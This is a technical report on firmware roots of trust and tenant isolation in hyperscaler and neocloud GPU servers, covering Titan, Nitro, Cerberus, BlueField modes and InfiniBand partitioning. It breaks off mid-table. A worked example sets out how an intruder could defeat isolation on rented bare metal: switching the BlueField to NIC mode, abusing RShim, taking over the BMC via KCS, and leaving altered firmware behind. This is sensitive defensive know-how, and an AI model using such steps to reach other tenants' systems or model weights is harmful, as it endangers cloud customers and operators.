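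When Google moves a machine to a new kernel, its automation system sends the intended version to the credential system. The credential system requests a key from Titan that works only if that version boots, then checks that the rule on the key matches the intended version. If it does, the credential system issues a new credential, encrypts it with the key and stores it on the machine's disk. At the next boot, the operating system gets the credential only if every recorded measurement fits the rule.

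A machine that boots anything Google's rule doesn't allow can't decrypt its credential, so it can't join its cluster or receive jobs and user data until an automated repair succeeds. Any machine that can use its credential has already met the rule, so Google doesn't need to check each machine's health separately.

The same method covers bugs in Titan's own firmware. Firmware version 5, for example, can obtain the chip's keys for versions 1 to 5 but not for version 6. After fixing a serious flaw in version 5, Google issues credentials that need the version 6 key, and a chip still running the flawed firmware can't open them.

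This gives Google good evidence about its own fleet. Tenants get less, because Titan's reports go to Google's control plane, and Google's documents on Titan describe no signed statement that a tenant could check independently.

### AWS: the chip that takes orders from a card

On AWS servers, the root of trust is the Nitro Controller, the card that manages the rest of the machine. The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and extends the Controller's authority to it. AWS says this chip controls the physical reset pins of both the CPUs and the BMC.

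The Controller first checks its own early firmware using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores measurements and keys. If the firmware hasn't changed, the TPM's keys unlock the data that the Controller needs to continue. Otherwise, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. Once the Controller has started, it verifies the boot firmware, the BMC firmware and the other system firmware, then instructs the Security Chip to release the CPUs and the BMC.

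The Security Chip keeps working after boot. It intercepts operations on the main board's permanent storage and slow management connections, and the Controller has to approve any firmware update. AWS's separate guidance for customers who run SAP software says that hardware blocks all writes to this storage. Both accounts can be true if the total block covers only writes from the main CPU. The Security Chip also sits between the BMC and the CPU on their PCIe connection, where it can act as a firewall. Google does not describe a similar barrier for Titan.

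AWS doesn't describe how it repairs altered firmware on the main board. The Controller stores the whole system's firmware on its own encrypted drive, so it can probably write a clean copy back. This design puts a lot of trust in the Controller, which is a larger computer than Titan and has a network connection. AWS has applied mathematical proof methods to the Controller's boot code, partly because nobody can patch the part in ROM after manufacture.

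### Microsoft: Cerberus and the secure control module

Microsoft's Cerberus measures more parts. Microsoft says the measurements can validate the host, the BMC and all peripherals, including network cards and systems-on-a-chip. Cerberus checks the measurements against a manifest of authorized firmware versions and sends the result to Azure's Host Attestation Service. Only hosts that pass this attestation may join the fleet and run customers' work.

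Checking the network cards matters on GPU servers because altered firmware on a card with GPUDirect RDMA could read model weights directly from GPU memory. Google also requires its trusted peripherals to prove their identity and firmware, but Microsoft's public description of Cerberus is the most explicit about which parts it covers.

Microsoft says Cerberus complies with NIST 800-193, a US guideline on protecting firmware, detecting changes to it and recovering from them. Microsoft's overview explains how Cerberus detects changes but not how it recovers from them.

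| | Google Titan | AWS Nitro Security Chip | Microsoft Cerberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Titan, then Google's control plane | The Nitro Controller | Cerberus, then the Host Attestation Service |
| What it covers | Boot firmware of the processor it serves, such as a CPU or BMC | Boot, BMC and other system firmware | Host, BMC and all peripherals |
| If a check fails | The processor stays in reset; the machine can't open its credential | CPUs and BMC stay in reset | The host can't join the fleet |
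| Repair | From a backup held by one Titan, on newer boards | Not described | Not described in the overview |

Microsoft also lists "secure control modules" among Azure's layers of protection but doesn't explain them. In the standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, such a module is a removable card that holds the BMC and the security chips. A company can then use the same management hardware with several motherboards and replace it without replacing the server. NVIDIA's DGX B300 also has its BMC on a replaceable module, so this approach isn't unique to hyperscalers.

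### The Integrated HSM

Cerberus protects Microsoft's firmware, while the Azure Integrated HSM protects customers' keys by using them without releasing them to software. Clouds usually run hardware security modules (HSMs) as a central service. According to *Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation* (Russinovich, 2024), a program then either waits for the network each time it uses a key or loads the key into its own memory, where the protection is weaker.

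Microsoft puts an HSM inside the server, and the hardware divides it into separate partitions for different workloads. Microsoft says it designed the chip to meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a US government standard that requires strong tamper resistance. That is a design goal rather than a certification. Microsoft has also published the firmware and an outside audit report. It planned to offer the HSM to customers first on its V7 virtual machines, so some tenants may not be able to use the chip even if their server has one.

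If a customer encrypts a weight file with a key kept in a hardware security module (HSM), someone who copies the server's memory won't find the key there. But an intruder inside the customer's virtual machine could use the HSM to decrypt the file just as the customer does.

### Caliptra

Titan's position on the SPI bus is also a weakness. Someone with access to the motherboard could attach a device there that gives Titan clean firmware and the processor different firmware. Google Cloud says attackers can bypass an external root of trust this way, and its newer designs also put a root of trust inside the processor's silicon.

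AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for checking firmware at boot that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other chips. It measures the firmware and configuration of the chip around it, signs the measurements with a key that the hardware protects, and reports them. The measurements cover debugging settings because a chip's debug interface can give deeper access to data than any other route. Google won't run customers' work on a machine whose report differs from the intended state.

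Caliptra doesn't replace Titan on Google's servers, because it attests to only one chip, while Titan controls when the board starts and holds the firmware copies needed for repair. Caliptra's open design lets outsiders look for flaws, but a buyer still has to trust that the manufactured chip matches it.

It is hard to tell which products contain Caliptra. Google says either Titan or Caliptra protects its offload processors, which it doesn't sell. It describes Caliptra as a root of trust for CPUs, GPUs and its own TPU accelerators but names no models. Russinovich announced the integration of new hardware into Caliptra 2.0 but didn't name a processor either. A company that buys servers in late 2026 has to ask the chip maker whether a particular CPU or GPU includes Caliptra, and which version.

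### What a buyer of an OEM server gets

A neocloud that buys from a server manufacturer gets several roots of trust from different companies, usually without one chip that oversees them all. NVIDIA's GPUs check their own firmware. On Intel CPUs, Boot Guard checks the first block of boot firmware against a key that the server manufacturer chose and locked into the hardware. AMD has an equivalent. The manufacturer decides whether to turn these features on, so the buyer has to ask whether they are on. The BMC usually has its own check with the manufacturer's key, and researchers have found ways to bypass it on Supermicro boards.

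*Google Titan*, an undated online text, likens Titan's functions to those of Boot Guard and Cerberus. The comparison is fair for checking the first firmware on a CPU. The main difference is who holds the keys. Google signs the firmware for its own servers and can revoke a bad version across its fleet. The operator of an OEM server must wait for the manufacturer to fix a flaw, and an older version with a valid signature may still pass the check.

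Most servers can also have a TPM, which can give a neocloud much of the protection that a custom chip provides. Google says the sealing in Titan resembles the sealing in the TPM standard. An operator could therefore use a TPM to bind each server's network credential to the expected firmware, as Google does with Titan, and keep any machine that fails out of its cluster. The operator would need software and discipline to do this, but not a custom chip.

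A TPM doesn't hold the CPU in reset or restore altered firmware. Google says standard TPMs generally can't protect updates to the host's firmware or attest to their own firmware, though version 1.83 of the TPM standard adds features for the latter. Someone with physical access may also tamper with the connection between the TPM and the CPU. Google considers this a threat to its own machines too, and wants to combine the TPM's interface with Caliptra to prevent it.

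### Why keys fixed in silicon are hard to replace

Every chain of signature checks begins with code and a public key that nobody can change. This prevents an attacker from substituting their own key, but the owner can't fix mistakes either. Cadence notes that Titan's boot ROM has to be small and free of bugs because its contents are final once the design goes to the factory.

The signature method is just as permanent. If someone could work out the private key from the public one, they could sign malicious firmware that every chip with that public key would accept. A manufacturer can leave spare fuses for another key, but the chip still can't check a type of signature that its ROM and circuits don't support. Google limits the problem by keeping most of Titan's work, including the check of the server's boot firmware, in updatable firmware. Only the ROM's check of Titan's own firmware is permanent.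 Google says this check uses "public key cryptography" but doesn't name the algorithm.

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves, today's common signature methods. No such computer exists yet, but a server bought now may still be running when one does. In December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods, which are intended to resist quantum computers. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the agency singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because weak protection at purchase may later "require costly hardware replacement". Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the advisory came ahead of a 1 January 2027 deadline in the agency's standard.

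Caliptra 2.0 includes Adams Bridge, a circuit that speeds up ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method. A chip with this circuit can check firmware signed with ML-DSA from the first time it boots. Older chips can't get the circuit through an update.

### The reports of November 2026

ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some problems of the kind ML-DSA depends on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by independent cryptographers, found that this attack doesn't threaten ML-DSA in practice. Even against the smallest version of ML-DSA, it would need far more than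 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. The attack's advantage appears only as one dimension of the problem grows, and ML-DSA fixes that dimension at 256.

The group expects others to improve the attack and doesn't know whether an improved version could work against the standard. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that a computer had checked the proofs but human mathematicians had not yet. The same cryptographers mention separate recent attacks on structured lattices that need only ordinary computers, but don't say how much computation those attacks take. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised companies that already use ML-DSA to change nothing for now.

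Rumours that an AI company had broken RSA spread at the same time. Martin called the claims false, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic's papers don't concern RSA. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity Monday* that Steve Weis had factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude's help. RSA keys in common use have at least 2,048 bits and are far harder to factor with known methods. The US government has said that recent discoveries revealed weaknesses in some cryptography, but that it sees no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto (2026) noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA didn't say which systems the discoveries affect.

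The review group still recommends moving to post-quantum standards, since a quantum computer could break today's methods with far less effort than the new attack needs. It also suggests combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. A chip designer can combine schemes by requiring two kinds of signature on the same firmware. But schemes built into ROM code mostly can't be replaced later, so the designer has to choose both before the chip is made.

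## Company documents: how GPU neoclouds build and isolate their servers

When a neocloud rents out a bare-metal server, the tenant controls the main CPU. There is no hypervisor to run a firewall or keep customers' networks apart, and the tenant's administrator can normally reconfigure any card in the machine. AWS handles this with its Nitro Cards. A neocloud that doesn't design chips can buy a DPU instead, and CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe all buy NVIDIA's BlueField.

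### A second computer in front of the server

A BlueField card contains Arm processor cores, a hardware switch and network ports. The cores run Linux independently of the operating system on the main CPU, and the card and server have separate BMCs. The tenant sees what looks like an ordinary network card, but the operator can control all traffic through it by programming the switch from the Arm cores.

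According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the card blocks the server's network access at startup until the software on the Arm cores has loaded its rules. That software can inspect the first packet of each new connection and write a rule for that connection into the hardware switch. The switch then handles later packets at full speed without sending them through the Arm cores.

Whether the tenant can interfere with this depends on the card's mode:

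| Mode | Arm cores | What the server's administrator can do to the card |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | Off, on BlueField-3 | Use it as a normal network card, or switch it to DPU mode |
| DPU | Run the network | Update its firmware, reset it, or switch it to NIC mode |
| Zero trust | Run the network | Send and receive traffic, but not manage the card |

NVIDIA ships its BlueField-3 DPUs in DPU mode and a variant called the SuperNIC in NIC mode. Neither default is safe for rented bare metal. DPU mode treats the server's administrator as trusted, which makes sense for a company that runs its own servers, but on rented bare metal the administrator is the tenant. If the operator leaves the card in DPU mode, the tenant can switch off the firewall even though it runs on the card instead of the main CPU.

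Zero-trust mode can stop the server from taking ownership of the card's network port, reading its hardware counters, using its tracing tool, flashing its firmware and using RShim. RShim is a channel through which the server can reach the card's console and install a new operating system on it. The operator can set these restrictions individually, so a card can be only partly locked.

The server can't turn zero-trust mode on or off, either from its command line or its boot menu. The operator has to do it from the card's own Linux system or through the card's BMC. Most restrictions take effect immediately, but a change to RShim needs a power cycle, according to *mlxprivhost*, NVIDIA's manual for the locking tool. An operator who locked a card between rentals without a power cycle could leave RShim open.

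The lock depends on the operator's control of the management network. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) is a worked design for bare-metal clouds that treats the server as untrusted and manages each card through its BMC over a separate network. An engineer following it builds two private networks across four servers and checks that the servers in one can't reach those in the other. One line in a configuration file selects zero-trust mode, and removing it gives ordinary DPU mode. The design also requires the same root password for every card's BMC, so anyone with that password and a route to the management network could unlock all the cards. It is an example and doesn't describe any particular cloud, but operators may well copy it.

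A bare-metal tenant can check part of this by querying the card's mode with NVIDIA's configuration tool, which marks the setting as read-only if the card is in zero-trust mode. Because the card reports its own mode, the check would show that an operator forgot the lock but might miss tampering with the card.

### CoreWeave's Nimbus

CoreWeave rents out bare-metal servers through Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to the machines in a cluster. Nimbus, CoreWeave's own software for BlueField cards, consists of an Operator that runs on each card and a Controller that runs in CoreWeave's management cluster. When a customer requests a private network, Nimbus writes that network's policy directly to the cards.

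The private networks use VXLAN, in which the card wraps each of a tenant's packets in an outer packet that carries a number for that tenant's network. The card at the other end unwraps the packet and delivers it only within the network with the same number. Each tenant also gets a separate routing table, so two tenants can use the same internal addresses without conflict. CoreWeave uses the card to filter traffic between its clusters and the outside world, and divides its network into three zones: one for managing the cards and Kubernetes, one for customers' applications and one for external traffic.

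The switches at the top of each rack used to do some of this work, but in CoreWeave's design they only forward packets. This simplifies the network but makes the separation between tenants depend almost entirely on the cards.

VXLAN labels packets but doesn't encrypt them. CoreWeave writes that software on the card "can offload" encryption, but CoreWeave doesn't specify which traffic is encrypted. AWS says its network cards encrypt all traffic between compatible machines. A CoreWeave customer who wants to be sure weights are unreadable on the ordinary network should encrypt them in software, for instance with TLS, the standard that protects websites.

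Nimbus also manages servers as they move between customers. A new server first joins CoreWeave's internal onboarding cluster. Nimbus checks that the card has the right firmware and configuration, and that the server has joined the right customer's cluster and private networks. The server is stateless, meaning it keeps no permanent operating system. It loads one over the network at startup (PXE boot), and the card handles the network side of this.

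SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the neocloud guide, has also reviewed CoreWeave's clusters. In *CoreWeave*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel write that a server gets a clean network boot before another tenant can use it. This removes any changes the last tenant made to the operating system, but it doesn't by itself remove altered firmware. Against altered firmware, they list Secure Boot, Measured Boot and attestation through SPDM, a protocol that lets one component request proof of another's identity and firmware. They don't say which components CoreWeave checks this way.

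CoreWeave's storage system keeps copies of customers' files, which can include model weights, on the drives inside GPU servers so that the files load faster. Neither the review nor the Nimbus documentation describes how CoreWeave erases those drives between customers.

It is also unclear how many of CoreWeave's servers have a DPU. In June 2026, CoreWeave described the DPU as "affixed to each of our Nodes", and in July it wrote that each bare-metal node in its Kubernetes service includes a BlueField-3. In the blog post *Powering the Future of Innovation*, it claims to have put BlueField into every server "for years". But its security overview, updated on 30 September, refers only to DPUs "on supported Nodes" and doesn't list which nodes are supported. The exceptions may be a few older or CPU-only machines. Since the latest wording is also the most cautious, a customer should ask about the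 specific server type.

CoreWeave's documentation doesn't name the mode its cards run in, either. It describes the Arm processors as isolated from the main CPU, which would be true in both DPU mode and zero-trust mode. Since CoreWeave has built so much on these cards, it has probably locked them, but this is an inference.

### Lambda

Lambda buys servers from Supermicro. Lambda (2025) named models with NVIDIA's H200 and B200 GPUs, as well as GB200 and GB300 racks. How well Lambda isolates them depends on the product.

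Lambda is the only one of the four companies to state its DPU mode explicitly, which it does for a new product, Bare Metal Instances. Lambda runs the BlueField card in zero-trust mode and uses it to give the server a network identity and a boot disk. The card appears to the server over PCIe as an ordinary NVMe drive but supplies data stored elsewhere, much as a Nitro Card does with an EBS volume. Lambda uses the server's BMC to monitor the hardware and control the boot sequence.

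On AWS servers, the Nitro Controller verifies the BMC's firmware before the BMC may start. Lambda describes no such check, so its design depends on the BMC as well as the card, and outside researchers have found serious flaws in server manufacturers' BMCs. Lambda gives tenants direct access to the TPM, so they can compare its record of what the server booted with the firmware they expect, without relying on Lambda's own checks.

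Bare Metal Instances start with GB300 racks, so they are weak evidence about Lambda's existing eight-GPU servers. Lambda Private Cloud gives one customer a whole cluster of bare-metal machines with administrator access. Its BMCs and DPUs connect to a separate management network, but Lambda doesn't state the DPU's mode. The mode matters less here because the tenant has no other customers on the cluster to attack. Customers can also choose a support option under which Lambda has no login to the cluster after the handover.

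Lambda doesn't encrypt data moving between shared storage and servers in its Private Cloud, because it considers the physical separation sufficient. Model weights therefore cross the cluster's network in plaintext when a server loads them, unless the customer has encrypted the files.

The third product, 1-Click Clusters, shares more equipment among customers. According to Lambda's *Security posture*, each GPU server belongs to one customer at a time, but the management servers are virtual machines on hardware that several customers share. By default, customers can log in to the management servers directly from the internet and reach the GPU servers through them. An attacker who escaped from one virtual machine might reach another customer's management server, and from there that customer's GPU servers. Lambda attributes the separation on the ordinary network to "logical network segmentation"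 and doesn't mention a DPU.

### Crusoe and Nebius

Crusoe rents out virtual machines, which it runs with KVM and Cloud Hypervisor, an open-source program that creates each virtual machine. Unlike AWS, Crusoe doesn't describe how much of a normal Linux system remains on its servers' main CPUs, so it's hard to judge what a tenant who escaped from a virtual machine would find there.

Crusoe's network cards are BlueField-3s, and Crusoe (2025) announced that it was adding BlueField-4s to isolate virtual machines from each other. It didn't say which mode the cards run in. Locking the card is less urgent than on bare metal because a tenant would have to escape its virtual machine to the host before it could issue management commands. In *Neoclouds collaborate to transform AI infrastructure*, Hof (2026) reported from a Supermicro event that Supermicro works with Crusoe, but neither company says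 what share of Crusoe's servers Supermicro makes.

Nebius designs its own servers, which complicates the contrast between custom and commodity servers. In *Designing hardware for hosting AI-tailored GPUs*, Nebius explains that it was building its first H100 cluster from off-the-shelf servers while developing its own design. NVIDIA supplies the GPU board with eight GPUs already mounted, and Nebius designs the rest of the server, including how the board connects. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nebius bases its racks on designs from the Open Compute Project.

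According to Nebius' *2025 Sustainability Report*, the company's own servers made up "a significant part of the fleet" by 2025 and used about 20 percent less electricity than popular off-the-shelf models for the same computing. The report gives no exact share. Nebius cites cooling and power as its main reasons for designing servers, and its hardware overview mentions neither a DPU nor a dedicated security chip, so a company can evidently design a server without designing any security hardware. Conversely, hyperscalers use contract manufacturers as well as their own design teams, as IEEE ComSoc's *How it works* explains.

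Nebius isolates its customers with software. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Nebius* that the company puts customers in virtual machines even when they rent all eight GPUs in a server. It manages these with KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines inside Kubernetes, and keeps a lower Kubernetes layer that only Nebius can access. Customers never control the physical main board, so they can't easily rewrite the server's firmware, but Nebius has to keep its hypervisor free of exploitable bugs. Very large customers with long contracts can have bare metal, which would need other protections that Nebius hasn't described in its hardware overview.

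| | CoreWeave | Lambda | Crusoe | Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Dell for some racks; otherwise not stated | Supermicro, for several models | Supermicro, share not stated | Nebius' own designs and off-the-shelf servers |
| Rented as | Bare metal | Whole servers; shared management machines in one product | Virtual machines | Virtual machines; bare metal for some very large customers |
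| DPU | BlueField-3, on "supported" servers | BlueField, in two of the three products | BlueField-3, with BlueField-4 to follow | None mentioned |
| DPU mode | Not stated | Zero trust for Bare Metal Instances | Not stated | Not applicable if there is no DPU |

The Dell entry comes from Lockwood, who notes on his website that CoreWeave uses Dell hardware for its NVL72 racks.

A neocloud can buy control software instead of writing its own equivalent of Nimbus. Supermicro's *SuperCloud Director* is made for neoclouds and works with BlueField cards and NVIDIA's program for managing bare-metal servers. Supermicro promises secure multi-tenant clouds, but its sales material gives little detail about the security mechanisms. A small cloud that buys both its servers and this software from Supermicro also depends on one supplier for much more of its security.

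### The network between GPUs

BlueField cards usually control only the ordinary network. Traffic between GPUs in different servers runs through separate cards, eight of them in a DGX B300. On a bare-metal server without a newer NVIDIA feature called Astra, the tenant controls those cards, which can use GPUDirect RDMA to read and write the GPU memory that holds model weights.

CoreWeave uses Ethernet for its ordinary network and InfiniBand between GPUs, according to NVIDIA. InfiniBand is a fast network common in supercomputers and large GPU clusters. Its central program, the subnet manager, finds all the switches and network cards, gives them addresses and chooses routes between them.

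The subnet manager can also divide the network with partition keys, or PKeys. A PKey is a 16-bit number in which 15 bits identify the partition and the remaining bit marks a member as full or limited. Two limited members can't communicate with each other, but each can communicate with a full member. The subnet manager writes a list of permitted keys to each network card, every packet carries one key, and the receiving card drops any packet whose key isn't on its list. Switches can make the same check.

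Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave changes the PKeys for each tenant and compare this to a VLAN, the usual way of dividing an Ethernet network. A PKey identifies a partition of the network and doesn't encrypt traffic, so isolation depends on whether a tenant can change the list of partitions its card may join. InfiniBand has a separate management key, which stops anyone without it from changing a card's or switch's settings. Nanos and colleagues don't mention whether CoreWeave sets management keys, or whether its switches, as well as its cards, check PKeys. The switch check is particularly useful on bare metal, where the tenant controls the card.

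Lambda physically separates customers on its fast network, InfiniBand. On 1-Click Clusters, each customer's InfiniBand traffic travels only over links dedicated to that customer. In Private Cloud, the whole InfiniBand network belongs to one customer, and Lambda gives all the GPU servers unrestricted access to each other. This keeps out other customers, but an intruder on one GPU server can try to attack all the others. Nanos and colleagues point out that even a company renting a whole data centre may want internal divisions, because interns, consultants and partner companies also use its machines.

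A feature called SHARP makes it harder to separate customers. During training, GPUs constantly add up numbers from many servers, and SHARP lets the InfiniBand switches do some of the adding. The switches then process the contents of customers' messages, which they would otherwise only forward. CoreWeave doesn't allow its highest-security customers to share an InfiniBand network that has SHARP turned on. In *We Pull Our Socks (SOC) Up For Security*, Lambda announced SHARP for its shared clusters. Lambda's dedicated links may reduce the risk, but the company doesn't say whether customers share switches.

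At Nebius, tenants' virtual machines use the InfiniBand cards without a virtualization layer, according to Nanos and colleagues. The cards' own settings or the switches therefore have to separate tenants on the fast network, as they do on bare metal. Nebius' hardware overview includes the number and speed of the cards but no description of how the company keeps tenants apart.

### BlueField Astra

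Astra, NVIDIA's new design for its Vera Rubin racks, puts the fast network under the DPU's control too. In an ordinary server, software on the main CPU configures the network cards that carry GPU traffic. Astra connects the BlueField-4 DPU directly to the ConnectX-9 cards inside the server and moves the configuration software to the BlueField's Arm cores.

The operator sends its network policies to the BlueField DPU through a separate management port. The DPU programs the ConnectX-9 cards, which enforce the policies in hardware. The tenant's GPUs exchange data through these cards at full speed, but the tenant's operating system can't change the cards' management settings or see how the operator has set up the network. NVIDIA claims that the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the server "for the first time".

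If it works as described, this would close a large gap on bare-metal servers and give the operator one place to log and restrict traffic on both networks. NVIDIA doesn't mention encryption of GPU traffic in its description of Astra, and NVLink traffic doesn't pass through these cards. The protection still depends on the operator's software and on the operator's control of the BlueField management port.

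Existing GB200 and GB300 racks can't use Astra, because it needs the BlueField-4 and its connections to the ConnectX-9 cards. CoreWeave says in its blog post about BlueField-4 that it plans to use Astra. NVIDIA describes Astra only with a BlueField managing the ConnectX cards, which is a problem for clouds that have their own offload cards. Google, for example, may have to add a BlueField to its planned Vera Rubin servers or find another way to manage their ConnectX cards.

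### The NVIDIA parts that hyperscalers buy too

Hyperscalers, like neoclouds, get much of each GPU server from NVIDIA. AWS, Google and Microsoft all buy its GPUs, including their firmware and root of trust, and their GB200 and GB300 racks also use its Grace CPUs and NVLink connections. Google and Microsoft also use NVIDIA network cards to connect GPU servers, but AWS does not.

A flaw in any of these parts could affect both kinds of cloud, and both would have to wait for NVIDIA's fix. They differ most clearly in the ordinary network and server management, where hyperscalers use Nitro, Titanium or Azure Boost and neoclouds use BlueField, the manufacturer's BMC and their own software.

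### Worked example: an intruder with full control of the server

Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's credentials at an AI company and becomes administrator of a bare-metal server that the company rents. The server has a BlueField-3 for the ordinary network and eight ConnectX cards for InfiniBand. Without further protection, the intruder can take the model weights on this server by copying the files or reading the weights from the host's memory as they load. This leaves open how far the intruder can get beyond this server.

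If the BlueField is in its default DPU mode, the intruder can switch it to NIC mode with one command. After a reset, the card's Arm cores stop running, along with the operator's firewall and the tenant's VXLAN. In a design like CoreWeave's, where the rack switches only forward packets, the server might then connect directly to the operator's underlying network, and the intruder could try to forge packets that carry another tenant's network number. But the operator should notice the mode change quickly, because its software on the card would stop responding.

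Using RShim would be less likely to be noticed. The intruder could install a modified operating system on the card that imitates the original, and look for the credentials the card uses to contact the operator's management systems. If the operator has locked the card in zero-trust mode, both routes are closed, and the intruder would have to find a bug in the software that processes the server's traffic, or reach the card's own BMC over the management network and log in.

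The lock on the BlueField doesn't protect the server's BMC. On many servers, the operating system can reach the BMC in two ways: through KCS, a simple interface for exchanging commands, and through a network link over internal USB. A server's administrator can often use KCS to create a BMC account without knowing an existing password. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave disables both connections, blocks BMCs from contacting one another and gives some very large customers access only to their own BMCs, through a controlled gateway. They also report that some other neoclouds give customers direct access to BMCs.

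On a server where KCS is open, the intruder could take over the BMC and use it to attack other BMCs on the same management network. The intruder may also be able to reach the BlueField through the BMC. NVIDIA lists a command that lets the server's BMC switch a card from DPU mode to NIC mode, and the operator can't lock this option. NVIDIA describes the same switch from zero-trust mode as unsupported and warns that a card with both settings may show "undefined behavior". The card might still accept the command, so an operator should test it.

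An intruder on a rented server can reach the next tenant through its firmware. Zero-trust mode can stop the intruder from flashing the BlueField, but the server also has boot firmware on the main board, and firmware in its GPUs, drives and ConnectX cards. Each manufacturer's signature checks have to protect that firmware. If one of these checks fails, a clean network boot would replace the operating system but leave the altered firmware in place. AWS blocks such writes to the main board with its Nitro Security Chip. A neocloud has to detect them through attestation before it rents out the server again, or rely on the customer to check the TPM, as Lambda's Bare Metal Instances allow.

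To reach current tenants over the ordinary network, the intruder would have to get past the BlueField, which drops traffic outside the company's private network as long as the lock holds. The lock has no effect on the InfiniBand network. If the intruder altered a ConnectX card, its PKey checks would be worthless, and the operator would need the switches to enforce the keys. On a Vera Rubin server with Astra, the intruder shouldn't be able to change the ConnectX cards' settings.

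A locked BlueField could also make it harder to copy the weights out of the data center. Its firewall keeps working after an intruder takes over the server, unlike a firewall in the server's operating system. The company could allow connections only to a short list of addresses, which would stop a simple upload to the intruder's machine. But CoreWeave's customers configure their networks through Kubernetes, and Nimbus applies those settings to the card. If the stolen credentials include permission to change those networks, the intruder may be able to request a looser policy and have CoreWeave's software install it.

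## Outside reviews, proofs and the Open Compute Project's audits

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies that build or run the servers, and outsiders have checked only a little of it. AWS has published the most outside scrutiny of its servers, namely one design review and the beginnings of a machine-checked proof. For parts that anyone can buy, the main source of outside checks is an audit programme that two hyperscalers help to run.

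### NCC Group's review of Nitro

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design of the Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report, concentrate on the administrative APIs, which are the commands AWS staff use to manage servers, and on how AWS writes and deploys the software behind them. AWS had made seven claims:

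1. AWS staff have no way to log in to a Nitro server.
2. No administrative API can reach customer content on the server.
3. Staff have no way to reach customer content on local disks or encrypted EBS volumes.
4. Staff have no way to read encrypted network traffic.
5. Every use of the APIs requires authentication and authorization.
6. AWS logs every use.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on one directly.

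Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. They based this on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and on internal design documents, which they read on an AWS system without taking copies. AWS had redacted parts of one document that describes the software for distributing Nitro updates and bears directly on claim 7.

The reviewers did no hands-on testing and didn't check in detail how AWS had implemented any component. Under their method, a claim could fail only if the design fell short, so a bug in well-designed software wouldn't have changed the result. They also say they can't vouch for what AWS told them, or that the running system matches the design.

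The review's scope matters even more than its method. It excluded the Nitro Hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, their firmware and software, and physical security. The review therefore doesn't cover a tenant who attacks the hypervisor to escape a virtual machine, or a technician who attacks the hardware with a PCIe analyser. It covers only a rogue AWS administrator.

It is quite informative about that attacker. An administrator receives a token that expires quickly and works only on the machines AWS issued it for, and quotas cap how many systems one person's misuse can affect. AWS logs refused requests as well as successful ones. Redford and Kuan say the worst a malicious administrator could do is comparable to a minor hardware failure, in that some customers' machines might stop but nobody would read their data. They also argue that AWS has no business reason to let its staff see customers' data.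 That is a fair point about the company, but it applies less to an employee who has taken a bribe.

AWS's descriptions of NCC Group's review have become broader. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, listed the seven claims and quoted the finding with its qualifier, "as a matter of design". Wilson (2026), in the slides *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, wrote that NCC Group "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". Wilson also claimed that the Nitro Security Chip protects against physical attacks, which NCC Group didn't assess.

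*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by another consultancy, Trail of Bits, covers enclaves, the isolated compartments that customers can set up beside their own virtual machines. It is mostly advice to developers on avoiding mistakes with attestation, random numbers and clocks, so it is more about how customers use enclaves than how well AWS isolates them.

### The proof behind the Nitro Isolation Engine

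AWS's newer evidence covers the hypervisor, which NCC Group left out. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that decides which memory belongs to which virtual machine, instead of leaving that decision to the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), it sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the stage-two translation tables, which the processor uses to turn the addresses a virtual machine sees into real locations in memory. A virtual machine cannot address a page that isn't in its table.

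The rest of the hypervisor must request changes from the engine through a small set of calls, and it can't access customers' memory directly. An attacker who took over that larger part should therefore be unable to read another customer's model weights. On older Nitro servers, only confidential computing would stop such an attacker.

AWS's team built the proof alongside the program. They wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted subset of the Rust language, and used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to define precisely what each μRust statement does. For each operation, they specified what must be true before and after it runs. They then proved that the code meets the specification for every possible input, whereas testing can only try some of them. Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. By the time of a 2026 conference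 on theorem proving, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the figure at about 330,000.

They prove three kinds of property:

- **Functional correctness.** The engine does what its specification requires. It also always finishes, never hits a runtime error and never touches memory it shouldn't.
- **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other one unchanged.
- **Confidentiality.** Take two runs that differ only in one virtual machine's private data. An observer sees the same thing in both, and so learns nothing about that data beyond what the rules allow the machine to release.

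The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine:

| Part of the system | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
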